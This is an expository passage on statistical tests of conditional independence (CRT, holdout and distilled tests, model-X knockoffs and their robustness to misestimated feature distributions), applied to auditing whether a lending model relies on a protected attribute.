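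Their proof first shows that a test which is valid for every distribution satisfying the null hypothesis must stay valid when the outcomes and the other features are held fixed. The null hypothesis then allows only one distribution for X_j, which the auditor knows, and the specific model implies one alternative. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the most powerful test between two such distributions uses the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. Here, that ratio is the likelihood times a factor that is the same for every redraw.

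For a linear model with normally distributed noise, the best test rejects when the squared prediction errors are small compared with those on redrawn data. If the effect of X_j is small, this test is approximately the same as one using the centred statistic.

An auditor doesn't know the correct model, and a statistic that is best for one kind of reliance can miss another completely. Suppose a lender's score is 0.6 + 0.1A in postcode 1 and 0.6 − 0.1A in postcode 0. The centred statistic gets +0.9 from the first postcode and −0.9 from the second. Each is ten standard deviations from zero, but they cancel when added. An auditor who added their absolute values instead would easily detect the reliance.

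*Fit CATE Once* (2026) proves a related result for randomised experiments in which a treatment's effect varies between people but is close to zero on average. A statistic based on the likelihood ratio can detect this variation in large samples. With a competing statistic, the test rejects the null hypothesis no more often than it would if the treatment did nothing, even if the analyst knows the true average outcomes.

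The choice of statistic matters for other randomisation tests too. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) analyses tests that shuffle a feature only among similar cases. With a well-chosen statistic and groups of two cases, such a test needs a signal at most a constant factor stronger than the best possible test needs. Larger groups give more power, but the cases in them may be less alike, which can cause false alarms.

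### The holdout randomisation test

In practice, researchers use machine learning to approximate the unknown relationship, which can make the test very slow. Candès and colleagues used a coefficient from the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. The auditor has to refit the regression for every redraw, so testing 1,000 features with 1,000 redraws each would take about a million fits.

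Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, avoid the refitting. They train a model once on one part of the data and measure its average error, or loss, on the rest. They then redraw X_j in the held-out cases, run the same model on the altered cases and measure the loss again. A low loss is now the evidence against the null hypothesis, so the p-value counts the redraws whose loss is at least as low as the real one:

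p = (1 + number of redrawn losses no larger than the real loss) / (K + 1)

The test is valid for any model, however bad, because it is a special case of the conditional randomisation test. *Black Box FDR* (Tansey, Wang and colleagues, 2018), by some of the same researchers, describes a related method that uses a neural network's confidence as the statistic instead of its accuracy.

An auditor can run the holdout test on a deployed model, given query access and labelled cases that were not in its training data. The null hypothesis is still the label-level one, but the result also depends on the model. If the model ignores X_j, redrawing X_j changes none of the predictions, so all K redrawn losses equal the real one and p = (1 + K)/(K + 1) = 1. Model P therefore always gets a p-value of 1 when the auditor redraws A.

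A rejection is thus evidence that the true outcome depends on X_j given the other features, and that the model uses X_j. For a deterministic model, any p-value below 1, even 0.6, proves that the model uses X_j, because at least one prediction must have changed. The 5% error rate applies only to the claim about the true outcome.

A non-rejection does not show that the feature is irrelevant to the label or that the model ignores it. Model D will usually pass, because the label-level null is true in the lender example. Discrimination can even help a model pass. Suppose that applicants with A = 1 repay more often than their neighbours, but the model rates them lower. Its predictions will tend to be worse with the real attributes than with redrawn ones, so the p-value will be close to 1 even though repayment depends on A and the model uses it.

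To test the output-level null instead, the auditor can treat the recorded scores as the outcome and use the deployed model to predict them. If the model is deterministic, the loss on the real data is zero, and the loss on redrawn data is above zero if any applicant's score changes. This amounts to querying the model with each applicant's attribute altered, using only combinations of features that could occur.

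### What the holdout test found

Tansey and colleagues tried the test on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 cases and 500 correlated features, 40 of which affected the outcome. They aimed for a false discovery rate of 10%. With a neural network as the model, ordinary shuffling gave a rate of nearly 80%. Redrawing from an estimated conditional distribution, with a correction for errors in the estimate, gave a rate close to the target.

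Power generally rose with the accuracy of the predictive model. The lasso did best, finding 45% of the relevant features on average, while a knockoff method that used lasso coefficients found 15%. When the researchers combined the knockoff selection rule with held-out loss, power rose to about that of the holdout test, so the knockoff method's low power was probably due to its statistic. However, the hybrid did not always control false discoveries.

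The test had low power with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree only checks whether a feature is above or below certain cut-offs. A redrawn value is often on the same side as the real one, so the prediction stays the same, and the resulting ties raise the p-value. An auditor can expect the same problem with a model that outputs only "approve" or "decline".

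The researchers also reanalysed two published studies that had ranked features by importance. One used an elastic net, a relative of the lasso, to predict how cancer cells respond to the drug PLX4720. At a false discovery rate of 20%, the holdout test selected only five of the ten top-ranked genetic features. The fourth-ranked feature had a p-value of 0.997. The test also selected 33 lower-ranked features, including one ranked 672nd.

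The other study used random forests to predict whether people think a molecule smells of baking. Of the ten top-ranked features, the test selected only the first, similarity to isovanillin. This is only weak evidence that the other nine don't matter, because the test has little power with random forests. Several of the nine also measured similarity to other forms of vanillin, so each may have added little once the rest were known.

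Researchers have also used these tests to choose a model's inputs before deployment. Sudarshan describes a project at the NYU Langone hospitals during the first Covid-19 wave, when doctors needed to know which patients they could safely discharge. The project used conditional randomisation tests to narrow more than 60 chart variables to just over a dozen that could predict a serious deterioration within 96 hours. The hospitals deployed a model built on that shorter list. A label-level test suits this task because the aim is to find which variables carry information about patients, and there is no deployed model to audit yet.

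### The distilled test

When the data are split, the cases used for training cannot be used for testing. Tansey and colleagues also offer a version that rotates the held-out part so that every case is used for testing. This version had more power in their simulations, but they did not prove that it is valid.

*Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation* (Liu, Katsevich and colleagues, 2020) introduces another way to avoid refitting. The method first predicts the outcome from every feature except X_j. This step is slow but runs only once, because redrawing X_j changes neither the outcome nor the other features. The statistic then measures the association between the residual from this prediction and the residual of X_j, which is X_j minus its expected value given the other features. Each redraw requires only a simple calculation. If X_j is normally distributed given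 the other features, a formula gives the p-value without any redraws.

The centred statistic for Model D is a small example of this method, with the average score in each postcode as the prediction. The auditor didn't need to query the model, because the recorded scores served as the outcome. If the auditor used repayment as the outcome instead, a rejection would give no information about what the model uses, whereas a rejection from the holdout test would.

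Katsevich and Ramdas calculated the power of the distilled test when the outcome equals βX_j, plus some function of the other features, plus normal noise. In large samples with a small effect β, its power is that of a test on a single normal measurement with variance 1 and mean

√n × β × s / √(σ² + E²)

Here, n is the number of cases, s² is the average variance of X_j given the other features, and σ² is the noise variance. E² is the average squared error of the prediction from the other features, weighted by the variance of X_j given those features. A bad prediction acts like extra noise. If the mean is 3 with a perfect prediction, a two-sided test at the 5% threshold has about 85% power. If E² equals σ², the mean falls to 2.1 and the power to about 56%. With enough data, the test will still detect any fixed effect of this form, however bad the prediction.

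The formula also shows that a strong proxy reduces the test's power. If the postcode almost determines the attribute, s is close to zero, and so is the mean. *CRT* (2026), which extends the distilled test to use data from outside sources, likewise finds that power rises with the variance left in X_j.

In simulations with 300 cases and 300 features, Liu and colleagues found that the distilled test was about 500 times faster than the original version, and neither was consistently more powerful. Across a wider range of simulations, the distilled test had consistently higher power than the holdout test, by up to about 50 percentage points. Katsevich and Ramdas had suggested that their theorem gives a reason to prefer statistics based on loss to those based on coefficients. The distilled test uses a coefficient and still outperformed the holdout test, so using all the data can matter more than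 the type of statistic.

The basic distilled test has almost no power to detect effects that depend on another feature, as when the score rises with A in one postcode and falls with it in the other. Liu and colleagues propose a second version that also checks whether the effect of X_j varies with a few of the strongest other predictors. This version had up to 25 percentage points more power than the basic test when such interactions existed, and slightly less when they did not.

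They also compared the methods on data from 1,396 breast cancer patients, looking for genes whose activity was related to cancer stage given the activity of the other genes. The original test took 443 minutes on average, the holdout test 3.1 and the distilled test 0.8. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the distilled test found five genes in more than 80% of its runs, while the other two usually found three. Other research has linked all five to cancer, but this is only modest confirmation because all 164 genes in the comparison came from an earlier study of breast tumours.

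## Knockoffs: screening many features at once

The CRT tests one feature at a time, so it takes a lot of computation when a model has hundreds of inputs. Candès and colleagues compared it with knockoffs on simulated data with 400 cases and 600 features. The CRT found somewhat more of the relevant features, but the comparison took about three years of computing time, of which knockoffs used six hours. Knockoffs are faster because the auditor makes one synthetic copy of every feature and fits a single model to the originals and copies together. A feature that matters should contribute more to that model than its copy does.

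### What makes a valid copy

The copy of X_j is written X̃_j. Model-X knockoffs must meet two conditions:

1. Swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
2. The copies are independent of the outcome given the real features. This is guaranteed if the auditor makes them without looking at the outcome.

The first condition means, for example, that the copy of income must be correlated with real rent exactly as real income is. Shuffling the rows of the table does not achieve this, because the shuffled columns keep their correlations with one another but lose their correlations with the originals. In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2015) simulated 100 correlated features, 30 of which affected the outcome, and aimed for a false discovery rate of 20%. The actual rate was 46% with shuffled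 copies and 12% with knockoffs. The rate was high with shuffled copies because an irrelevant feature is correlated with the relevant ones and its shuffled copy is not, so the original tends to score higher than the copy even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

If the features are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, valid copies are easy to construct. The auditor makes the features and copies jointly normal with covariance

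G = [ Σ, Σ − diag(s) ; Σ − diag(s), Σ ]

Here diag(s) is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers s_j, small enough for G to be a valid covariance matrix. The covariance between two different features stays the same if the auditor replaces either or both with their copies. The covariance between a feature and its own copy is the feature's variance minus s_j. Given the real features as a row vector X, the copies are normal with mean X − XΣ⁻¹diag(s) and covariance 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s).

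Suppose there are two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The largest usable value of s is then 0.4 for both. For each applicant, the auditor draws one random number e with mean zero and variance 0.36 and computes

X̃_1 = (8X_2 − X_1)/9 + e and X̃_2 = (8X_1 − X_2)/9 + e

Each copy has a correlation of 0.8 with the other feature, as required, and 0.6 with its own original. If the two features had a correlation of 0.98, each copy would have a correlation of 0.96 with its original, and the model would have difficulty distinguishing the two. Strong proxies therefore reduce the power of knockoffs, as they do for the CRT.

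For other distributions, Candès and colleagues draw the copies one at a time. The first comes from the distribution of X_1 given the other features, the second from the distribution of X_2 given the other features and the first copy, and so on. In the lender example, the auditor first redraws the attribute A given the postcode, then draws the copied postcode given both the real and the copied attribute. If both attributes are 1, the copied postcode is 1 with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If they differ, the two postcodes are equally likely. With many features these distributions quickly become unmanageable, so researchers often settle for copies that match only the means and covariances.

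### From a fixed table to random features

Barber and Candès invented knockoffs for linear regression. They treated the table of features as fixed and used linear algebra to build copies with the right correlations within that table. Their guarantee requires more cases than features and an outcome that is a linear function of the features plus normal noise. The analyst does not need to know how large the noise is.

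Candès and colleagues moved the assumptions from the outcome to the features. Their model-X version allows the outcome to depend on the features in any way, and it allows more features than cases. But the auditor must know the joint distribution of all the features, which is more than a CRT of one feature requires.

### The filter

The auditor gives each feature a score W_j, which is positive if the original seems more important than its copy and negative if the copy does. A common choice is to fit the lasso to all the originals and copies and subtract the sizes of the coefficients:

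W_j = |coefficient of X_j| − |coefficient of X̃_j|

Swapping a feature with its copy must reverse the sign of its score and leave the other scores unchanged. Any method that treats originals and copies alike satisfies this rule. For example, the auditor could fit both a lasso and a random forest and use the importance scores from whichever predicts better.

A feature X_j is null if it is independent of the outcome given the other features. Swapping a null feature with its copy does not change the joint distribution of the features, copies and outcome, but it turns W_j into −W_j, so W_j and −W_j have the same distribution. The same argument applies to any set of null features swapped together, so the signs of the null scores behave like independent fair coin flips, whatever the sizes of the scores.

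This gives the auditor a way to estimate how many selections are false. About as many null features score above t as below −t, so the number of scores below −t is a cautious estimate of the number of false ones above t. For a target false discovery rate q, the filter uses the smallest threshold t, among the sizes of the nonzero scores, at which

(1 + number of W_j at or below −t) / (number of W_j at or above t) ≤ q

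It then selects every feature with a score of at least t. Suppose twelve features have the scores 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2.5, −2, 1.5, −1 and 0.5.

| Threshold t | Scores at or below −t | Scores at or above t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 9 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

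At q = 0.2, the threshold is 2.5 and the filter selects eight features. At q = 0.1, it selects nothing, because the ratio only gets larger above t = 2.5 and never falls to 0.1.

### Why the false discovery rate stays below q

Let V⁺ be the number of null features that score at or above the chosen threshold, and V⁻ the number that score at or below its negative. The threshold rule ensures that 1 + V⁻ is at most q times the number of selected features. Therefore

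V⁺ / (number selected) ≤ q × V⁺ / (1 + V⁻)

The left side is the share of false selections, so its average is at most q if the average of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1. For a threshold fixed in advance, with m null scores beyond it in either direction, V⁺ is the number of heads in m fair coin flips, and the average of this ratio is 1 − 1/2^m. With m = 2, for example, the ratio is 2, 1/2 or 0 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its average is 0.75.

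Because the real threshold depends on the data, Barber and Candès treat the search for it as a process that starts at the smallest score and moves up until the rule is met. They prove that the expected ratio cannot increase during the search, so stopping at a favourable point does not push it above 1.

The 1 in the numerator matters most when few features are relevant. If none are, the score furthest from zero is positive half the time, and without the 1 the ratio at that score would be 0/1. The filter would then select at least one feature in at least half of such audits. Every selection would be false, so the false discovery rate would be at least 50% whatever the target. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026) notes that the added 1 is necessary in general.

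### Why the filter cannot certify one attribute

The numerator is at least 1, so the filter selects either at least 1/q features or none. That minimum is ten features at q = 0.1 and twenty at q = 0.05. The lender has only two features to test, the postcode and the attribute, so the filter cannot select anything unless q is at least 0.5.

Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) call this the threshold phenomenon in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*. They simulated 200 clinical trials of five drugs each, in which 10 of the 1,000 drugs worked. At a target of 20%, knockoffs found far more of the effective drugs than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works from p-values. At 5%, knockoffs had almost no power.

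The guarantee is also an average that counts empty lists as error-free. Suppose a model depends on 5 of its 100 inputs, these have the five highest scores, and q = 0.1. The filter usually selects nothing. About 3% of the time, the next five features by score magnitude, all null, happen to have positive scores, and the filter returns a list of ten or more features. The model depends on at most five of them. Every non-empty list is therefore at least half false, but the false discovery rate is only about 2%, well within the target.

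A null feature beats its copy half the time, so a single feature's comparison is weak evidence, just as a CRT with a single redraw cannot give a p-value below 1/2. The filter gets stronger evidence by pooling comparisons across many features, so whether it selects a feature depends on the others' scores. In the worked example, it selected the feature with a score of 2.5 alongside seven stronger ones. If five of those seven had scored zero, it would have selected nothing, even with the score of 2.5 unchanged.

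When an auditor runs the filter on all inputs but reports only the protected attributes it selects, the bound on the false discovery rate does not cover that shorter list. If 2 of 20 selections are false, they could be sex and race. Luo and colleagues point out that, in general, removing items from a list of discoveries can raise its false discovery rate.

Researchers have relaxed some of these limits. Luo and colleagues add a second test for features that the filter missed, using the part of the permitted error that the filter leaves unused. The result always includes the filter's selections and often adds more, but it takes more computing. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) lets an analyst who finds nothing at the planned level report selections at a higher one, with a guarantee that accounts for the change. Without such a correction, the auditor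 in the worked example could not validly switch to 0.125 after seeing an empty list at 0.1. Janson and Su (2015), in *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs*, bound the probability of making k or more false selections in linear regression, whereas a low average error can still allow an occasional very bad list. For one attribute named in advance, though, the CRT is more direct because it gives a p-value for that attribute.

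### Different copies, different lists

The knockoff copies are random, so two auditors with the same data can get different lists. Candès and colleagues ran the filter ten times on genetic data from 4,913 people, with a target false discovery rate of 10%, to find which of 71,145 clusters of correlated variants were linked to Crohn's disease. The filter selected 18 clusters per run on average, but 38 different clusters appeared at least once. Five appeared in all ten runs, and eleven appeared once. A study about ten times as large confirmed four of the five stable clusters and four of the eleven that appeared once. In a dispute over a lending model, either side could rerun the filter until it got a convenient list.

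An early method counted how often each feature was selected across repeated runs, but it could bound only the expected number of false selections, not their share. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, restored the bound on the share using *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on one another, which is not true of p-values.

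With p features in total, each run gives a selected feature the value

e_j = p / (1 + number of scores at or below minus the threshold)

and gives every other feature zero. These values meet a slightly weaker condition than ordinary e-values: their expected values, added up over the null features, come to at most p. This follows from the same bound on V⁺/(1 + V⁻) and is enough for the proof. The auditor averages each feature's values over many sets of copies, then finds the largest k for which at least k features have an average of p/(qk) or more, and selects those features.

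In the worked example, p = 12 and each of the eight selected features gets a value of 12. Suppose that over many runs seven of them are always selected, the eighth is selected half the time, and no run has a negative score beyond its threshold. The seven then average 12 and the eighth averages 6. At q = 0.2, selecting eight features requires each to average at least 7.5, which the eighth does not. Selecting seven requires an average of at least 8.6, which the other seven all meet, so the final list contains those seven.

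Ren and Barber tested the derandomised filter on 1,840 HIV samples, looking for mutations that make the virus resistant to the drug lopinavir. Over 50 repetitions, the ordinary filter gave inconsistent results for many mutations, selecting them in some runs but not others. For nearly every mutation, the derandomised version was consistent, selecting it either almost always or almost never. In simulations, it had about the same power as the ordinary filter when effects were strong and less power when they were weak.

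Averaging does not remove the minimum list size. No average can exceed p, so the selection rule requires k to be at least 1/q. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) gives an improved version of this rule that is never less powerful than the one Ren and Barber use.

### Using the model's output as the outcome

To study the lender's model rather than repayment, the auditor uses the model's score as the outcome, as with the CRT. The proof still works because it requires no assumption about how the outcome arises. The deployed model has no inputs for the copies, so the auditor trains a new model to predict the deployed model's scores from the original features and their copies. If the new model is poor, the filter loses power but keeps its error guarantee.

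The guarantee may then be too easy to meet, because the output-level null is usually false for nearly every input of a dense neural network. If no input is null, any list of selected inputs has a false discovery rate of zero. The filter can still rank inputs by how strongly they affect the score, but the error bound no longer separates important inputs from trivial ones.

The filter can also miss an input that the model uses if another input determines it, as with a perfect proxy. Candès and colleagues accept this because such a variable would give a scientist no new information. But a hiring model might receive both an applicant's age and a separate field for being over forty, and subtract points when that field is true. The field is null given age, so the filter may not select it. An auditor can avoid this by treating closely related inputs as one group, as Candès and colleagues did with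 genetic variants, but a finding then applies only to the group as a whole.

An auditor with query access can know the feature distribution exactly by choosing it. They could generate artificial applicants from that distribution and collect the model's scores for them. Candès and colleagues mention a similar case, the analysis of numerical models such as climate models, where the researcher chooses the distribution of the inputs. The audit's results would describe the model's behaviour on the artificial applicants, which might differ from its behaviour on real ones.

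### A knockoff test for a single feature

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, use knockoffs to test one feature, or one group, without the filter. Their *conditional predictive impact* (CPI) is the average increase in a model's loss when a copy replaces the real feature:

CPI = average of (loss with X̃_j − loss with X_j)

The auditor computes the difference between the two losses for each case, using cases that were not in the training data, and divides the average difference by its standard error. A one-sided t-test then gives a p-value and a confidence interval. For small samples, Watson and Wright instead swap the two losses within cases in every possible combination and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. The auditor does not have to refit the model, and the test has no minimum number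 of features.

The null hypothesis is that the real feature does not lower this model's expected loss compared with the copy. A rejection is therefore evidence about both the outcome and the model, as with the holdout randomisation test. The CPI differs from that test by using one copy and a t-test instead of many redraws. It also estimates how much the feature helps. But the t-test is only approximately valid, and the approximation improves with more cases.

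Using true labels as the outcome can make this test weak. Suppose the lender runs Model D, and its scores are now exactly the true chances of repayment, so that A matters to both the model and the outcome. The copied attribute differs from the real one for 18% of applicants, and each such change moves the score by 0.2. With squared error as the loss, the CPI is 0.18 × 0.2² = 0.0072. Individual repayment varies so much that the standard error with 200 applicants is about 0.0059. The test would detect the dependence only about a third of the time, and 80% power would require roughly 820 applicants. The centred CRT applied to Model D's scores detects its use of A almost every time with 200.

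Watson and Wright tested the conditional predictive impact (CPI) on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, using linear regression, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. Its false positive rate stayed at about 5% with all four kinds of model. Its power reached 100% for the stronger effects, except with a linear model fitted to nonlinear data. With 300 cases and 1,000 features, the CPI was more powerful than the knockoff filter when the features were independent, but less powerful when neighbouring features had correlations above 0.5.

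The results depend on the model being tested, which suits an audit. In data on Boston house prices, the share of homes built before 1940 improved the predictions of a support vector machine but made almost no difference to those of a linear model.

Watson and Wright also tested whether groups of genes help identify an aggressive type of breast cancer. The CPI flagged 660 of 2,609 groups, while two standard methods flagged 137 and 74. They find this notable because a conditional test should, if anything, flag fewer groups than methods that ignore correlations with other genes. Many of the top groups came from earlier cancer research, which is encouraging. However, they had only 94 tumour samples to learn the joint distribution of 13,064 genes from, and they warn that the CPI does not generally control false positives when the copies are poor. Some of the extra findings could therefore be false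 positives caused by poor copies.

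## What goes wrong when the feature distribution is estimated

The guarantees for the CRT and for knockoffs assume that the auditor knows how the features are distributed. In the lender example, the auditor had the right probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. Real auditors rarely have them. Fan, Gao and Lv (2023), in *ARK*, write that the feature distribution knockoffs require is "almost never available in practice". Auditors therefore estimate it and proceed as if the estimate were correct. When it is wrong, a model that does not rely on the tested feature can fail the audit.

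### Why the auditor has to assume something

Shah and Peters (2018) proved, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, that no useful test can avoid this problem by doing without knowledge of the features when the variable being held fixed is continuous, as income is. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which the feature and the outcome are conditionally independent, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which they are conditionally dependent, however large the sample. An auditor would detect dependence at least as often by ignoring the data and flagging 5% of models at random.

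The theorem covers all distributions with a joint density. It still holds if the variables are limited to a bounded range, or if the error rate only has to reach 5% in large samples, as long as it must do so uniformly across all distributions. Plain independence is much easier to test, because shuffling a column gives a valid test that can also have power.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. C is a random number, A is its thirtieth decimal digit plus some noise, and B is the same digit plus separate noise. A and B are independent given C, because C contains the digit, but their correlation is about 0.89 and C looks irrelevant to both. An auditor who didn't know to look at the thirtieth decimal place would wrongly report that A and B are strongly dependent given C.

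Shah and Peters use the same trick to prove the theorem. They start with any distribution in which the feature matters given income, and suppose that a test rejects more than 5% of the time there. They then cut off each income after a very large number of digits and write the digits of the feature after the cut. The new incomes differ negligibly from the old ones, so the test still rejects about as often. But the feature can now be read from the income, so it adds no information and the null hypothesis is true. The test is therefore not valid, because it rejects a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time.

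The model-X assumption rules out this construction. Hiding the feature in the digits of income changes the distribution of the feature given income, because each income then has only one possible feature value. If the auditor knows the real distribution, the test only has to be valid for null hypotheses that agree with it, so the CRT can have power.

That knowledge can't come from data alone, though. If some method could estimate every possible feature distribution accurately enough from a large sample, the CRT would be a valid and powerful test without assumptions, which the theorem rules out. The auditor has to make some assumption, such as that the distribution changes smoothly with income. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (2026) shows that a regularity condition of this kind on either the feature or the outcome is enough for a test that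 gives the right answer in large samples.

The theorem doesn't apply when the other inputs take only a few values. With two postcodes, the lender's auditor could shuffle the attribute among applicants in the same postcode without needing to know the 0.9 and 0.1.

### What a weaker guarantee allows

Most practical tests have only a *pointwise* guarantee. For each null distribution separately, the error rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, but some distributions may need far more data than others. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no test with this guarantee can eventually detect every dependence, even among distributions with densities. Earlier papers had described such tests, but their proofs were wrong. For any test with a pointwise guarantee, there are dependent distributions for which its power stays barely above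 5% in large samples.

The weaker guarantee does permit more than Shah and Peters's theorem does. Sutherland constructs a test whose rejection rate in large samples is

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ)

Δ measures the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1, and δ is a threshold that the analyst chooses. At α = 0.05, the test always detects a dependence of strength δ or more in the long run, but it detects one of strength δ/10 only 14.5% of the time. Lowering δ as the data accumulate would let the test detect every dependence, but under some null distributions it would eventually give a false positive almost every time.

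A pointwise guarantee gives an auditor little protection, because an audit has a fixed number of cases. At any sample size, a test with this guarantee can still have a 55% false positive rate for some model that does not rely on the feature.

### How much a wrong estimate can matter

He et al. doubt that hidden digits explain why conditional tests so often fail in practice. They studied a popular family of these tests and traced the false rejections to ordinary errors in estimating conditional means.

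For the CRT, Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, worked out how much harm such errors can do. If the null hypothesis is true,

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α + average total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the whole column

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if an observer could always tell them apart. If the real column came from the estimated distribution, the real and redrawn columns would be exchangeable and the test would be valid. Rejection is an event, so replacing the estimated distribution with the true one changes the probability of rejection by at most the distance between them, which gives the bound. The argument requires the auditor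 to choose the estimate and the statistic without using the audited feature values or outcomes.

The bound is demanding because the distance is measured over the whole column of n values. A small error for each applicant becomes easier to detect as n grows.

Suppose the auditor has the right kind of model for the feature and fits its d parameters by maximum likelihood on N separate cases. *Pinsker's inequality* states that the squared total variation distance is at most half the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The KL divergence adds up over independent cases, and for a fitted model it averages about d/(2N) per case. For n audited cases, the total is nd/(2N). The excess false accusation rate is therefore at most about

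√(nd / (4N))

With 10 parameters, 1,000 audited cases and 100,000 cases for fitting, the bound is 0.16. A test with a nominal 5% error rate is then guaranteed only to have an error rate of at most about 21%. To guarantee 6%, the auditor would need 25 million cases for fitting. If the auditor splits one dataset in half, so that N = n, the bound is above 1 for any model with more than four parameters and guarantees nothing.

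The number of cases needed for fitting grows faster if the auditor doesn't know the right kind of model. For a yes-or-no attribute, Berrett and colleagues give an excess false-positive rate of roughly √(n/N^a), where n is the number of audited cases and N is the number used for fitting. The exponent a is small and depends on the number of other features and on how smoothly the attribute's probability varies with them. If a = 0.5, an auditor who quadruples the number of audited cases needs sixteen times as many cases for fitting to keep the excess the same.

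These are worst-case figures. Berrett and colleagues proved that, if the number of redraws is large, some statistic reaches the bound at some threshold, but that statistic is designed to detect errors in the estimated distribution. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, call such bounds too pessimistic in practice.

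Simulations by Berrett and colleagues support this. They audited 50 cases with 20 other features, used the correlation between the feature and the outcome as the statistic, and estimated the feature's 20 coefficients on separate data. The error rate was close to 5% once the separate dataset had more than 50 cases. Even with 500 cases in that dataset, the largest number they tried, the formula above guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 76%.

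But this simulation was an easy case, because the other features explained only about 5% of the outcome's variance. An error in the feature's distribution given the other features causes false accusations when the outcome also depends on those features. An audit of a deterministic model is much more exposed to this problem, because the model's score depends only on its inputs. When Berrett and colleagues used a straight line for a curved relationship, the error rate rose, and it rose further as the curve became stronger.

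### How an innocent model fails the test

Model P scores applicants by postcode alone and never receives the attribute A. In postcode 1, the true probability that A = 1 is 0.90. Suppose the auditor instead uses 0.85, taken from an old census.

The auditor tests n applicants from postcode 1 with the statistic T = Σ A_i f_i. Each has a score of 0.7, so the real T averages 0.7 × 0.90n = 0.63n. The redrawn values average 0.7 × 0.85n = 0.595n, with a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(0.85 × 0.15 × n) = 0.25√n. The real value is therefore above the average of the redraws by

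z = 0.035n / (0.25√n) = 0.14√n standard deviations

| Applicants in postcode 1 | Average z | Total variation distance for the column | False accusation rate at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.55 | about 32% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 0.98 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 14 | 1.00 | practically 100% |

More data makes the error worse, because the gap caused by the wrong probability grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n. More redraws don't help, because they approximate the same wrong distribution more precisely. With 10,000 applicants, the auditor would get the smallest possible p-value and might mistake overwhelming evidence that the census figure is wrong for evidence against Model P.

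An audit of 10,000 applicants needs a very accurate estimate. If the auditor used 0.899 instead of 0.900, the false accusation rate would still be more than 9%.

An error in the other direction can make the test miss a model that relies on the feature. Suppose the auditor uses 0.95 and the lender runs Model D, which scores applicants by A alone. With 100 applicants in postcode 1, the real T averages 63, but the redrawn values average 64.6. Because the real T tends to fall below the redrawn values, the test rarely rejects, and collecting more data makes a rejection even less likely.

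Model P's score doesn't vary within a postcode, so every centred value is zero and the centred statistic would have cleared the model. This works because the auditor can calculate the average score in each postcode exactly. With many continuous inputs, the auditor would have to estimate that average too.

### The corresponding bound for knockoffs

The knockoff filter has a similar weakness. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, measure the quality of each copy by how well an observer who knew both the true and the estimated distributions could tell it from the original. For feature j, they add up over all cases

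K_j = Σ log [ P(real value) × Q(copied value) / (Q(real value) × P(copied value)) ]

P is the true distribution of the feature given the others and Q is the estimated one. If the estimate is exactly right, K_j is zero. For a target false discovery rate q and any ε of zero or more, the actual rate satisfies

FDR ≤ q × e^ε + P(K_j is above ε for at least one null feature)

If q is 10% and K_j is almost certain to stay below 0.2 for every null feature, the false discovery rate is at most about 12%. But if A is one null feature among many and the auditor copies it using 0.85 instead of 0.90, K_j averages 2.3 for 100 applicants in postcode 1. An ε of 2.3 gives a bound of 100%, because e^2.3 is about 10 and the bound multiplies q by e^ε.

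A refinement of the bound covers only false selections of features with K_j at or below ε. Their expected share of the list is at most q × e^ε, however bad the other copies are. One badly copied feature therefore doesn't remove the protection for the rest, although the auditor may not know which copies are bad.

Barber and colleagues also show that no general guarantee can be much better. If K_j is likely to be large for some feature, they can construct an outcome and a selection method with a false discovery rate of q under the estimated distribution but a higher rate under the true one. For small errors, the increase nearly matches their upper bound.

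For normally distributed features, they calculate that N must be much larger than n × s × (log p)², where p is the number of features and s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any column of the inverse covariance matrix. With n = 1,000, s = 10 and p = 100, the product is about 212,000.

As with the CRT, the worst case may be far from the typical one. Fan and colleagues consider an auditor who treats independent features as normal when they actually follow a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. With 1,000 cases and 500 features, the bound of Barber and colleagues is useful only if the t-distribution has far more than 700 degrees of freedom, although one with 30 is already hard to distinguish from a normal distribution. Fan and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate can still approach its target in large samples under much weaker requirements on the tails, even if the auditor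 estimates the distribution from the audited cases. They compare the values of the approximate copies with those of ideal ones, instead of comparing their distributions. This approach requires extra conditions, for example that few features are relevant.

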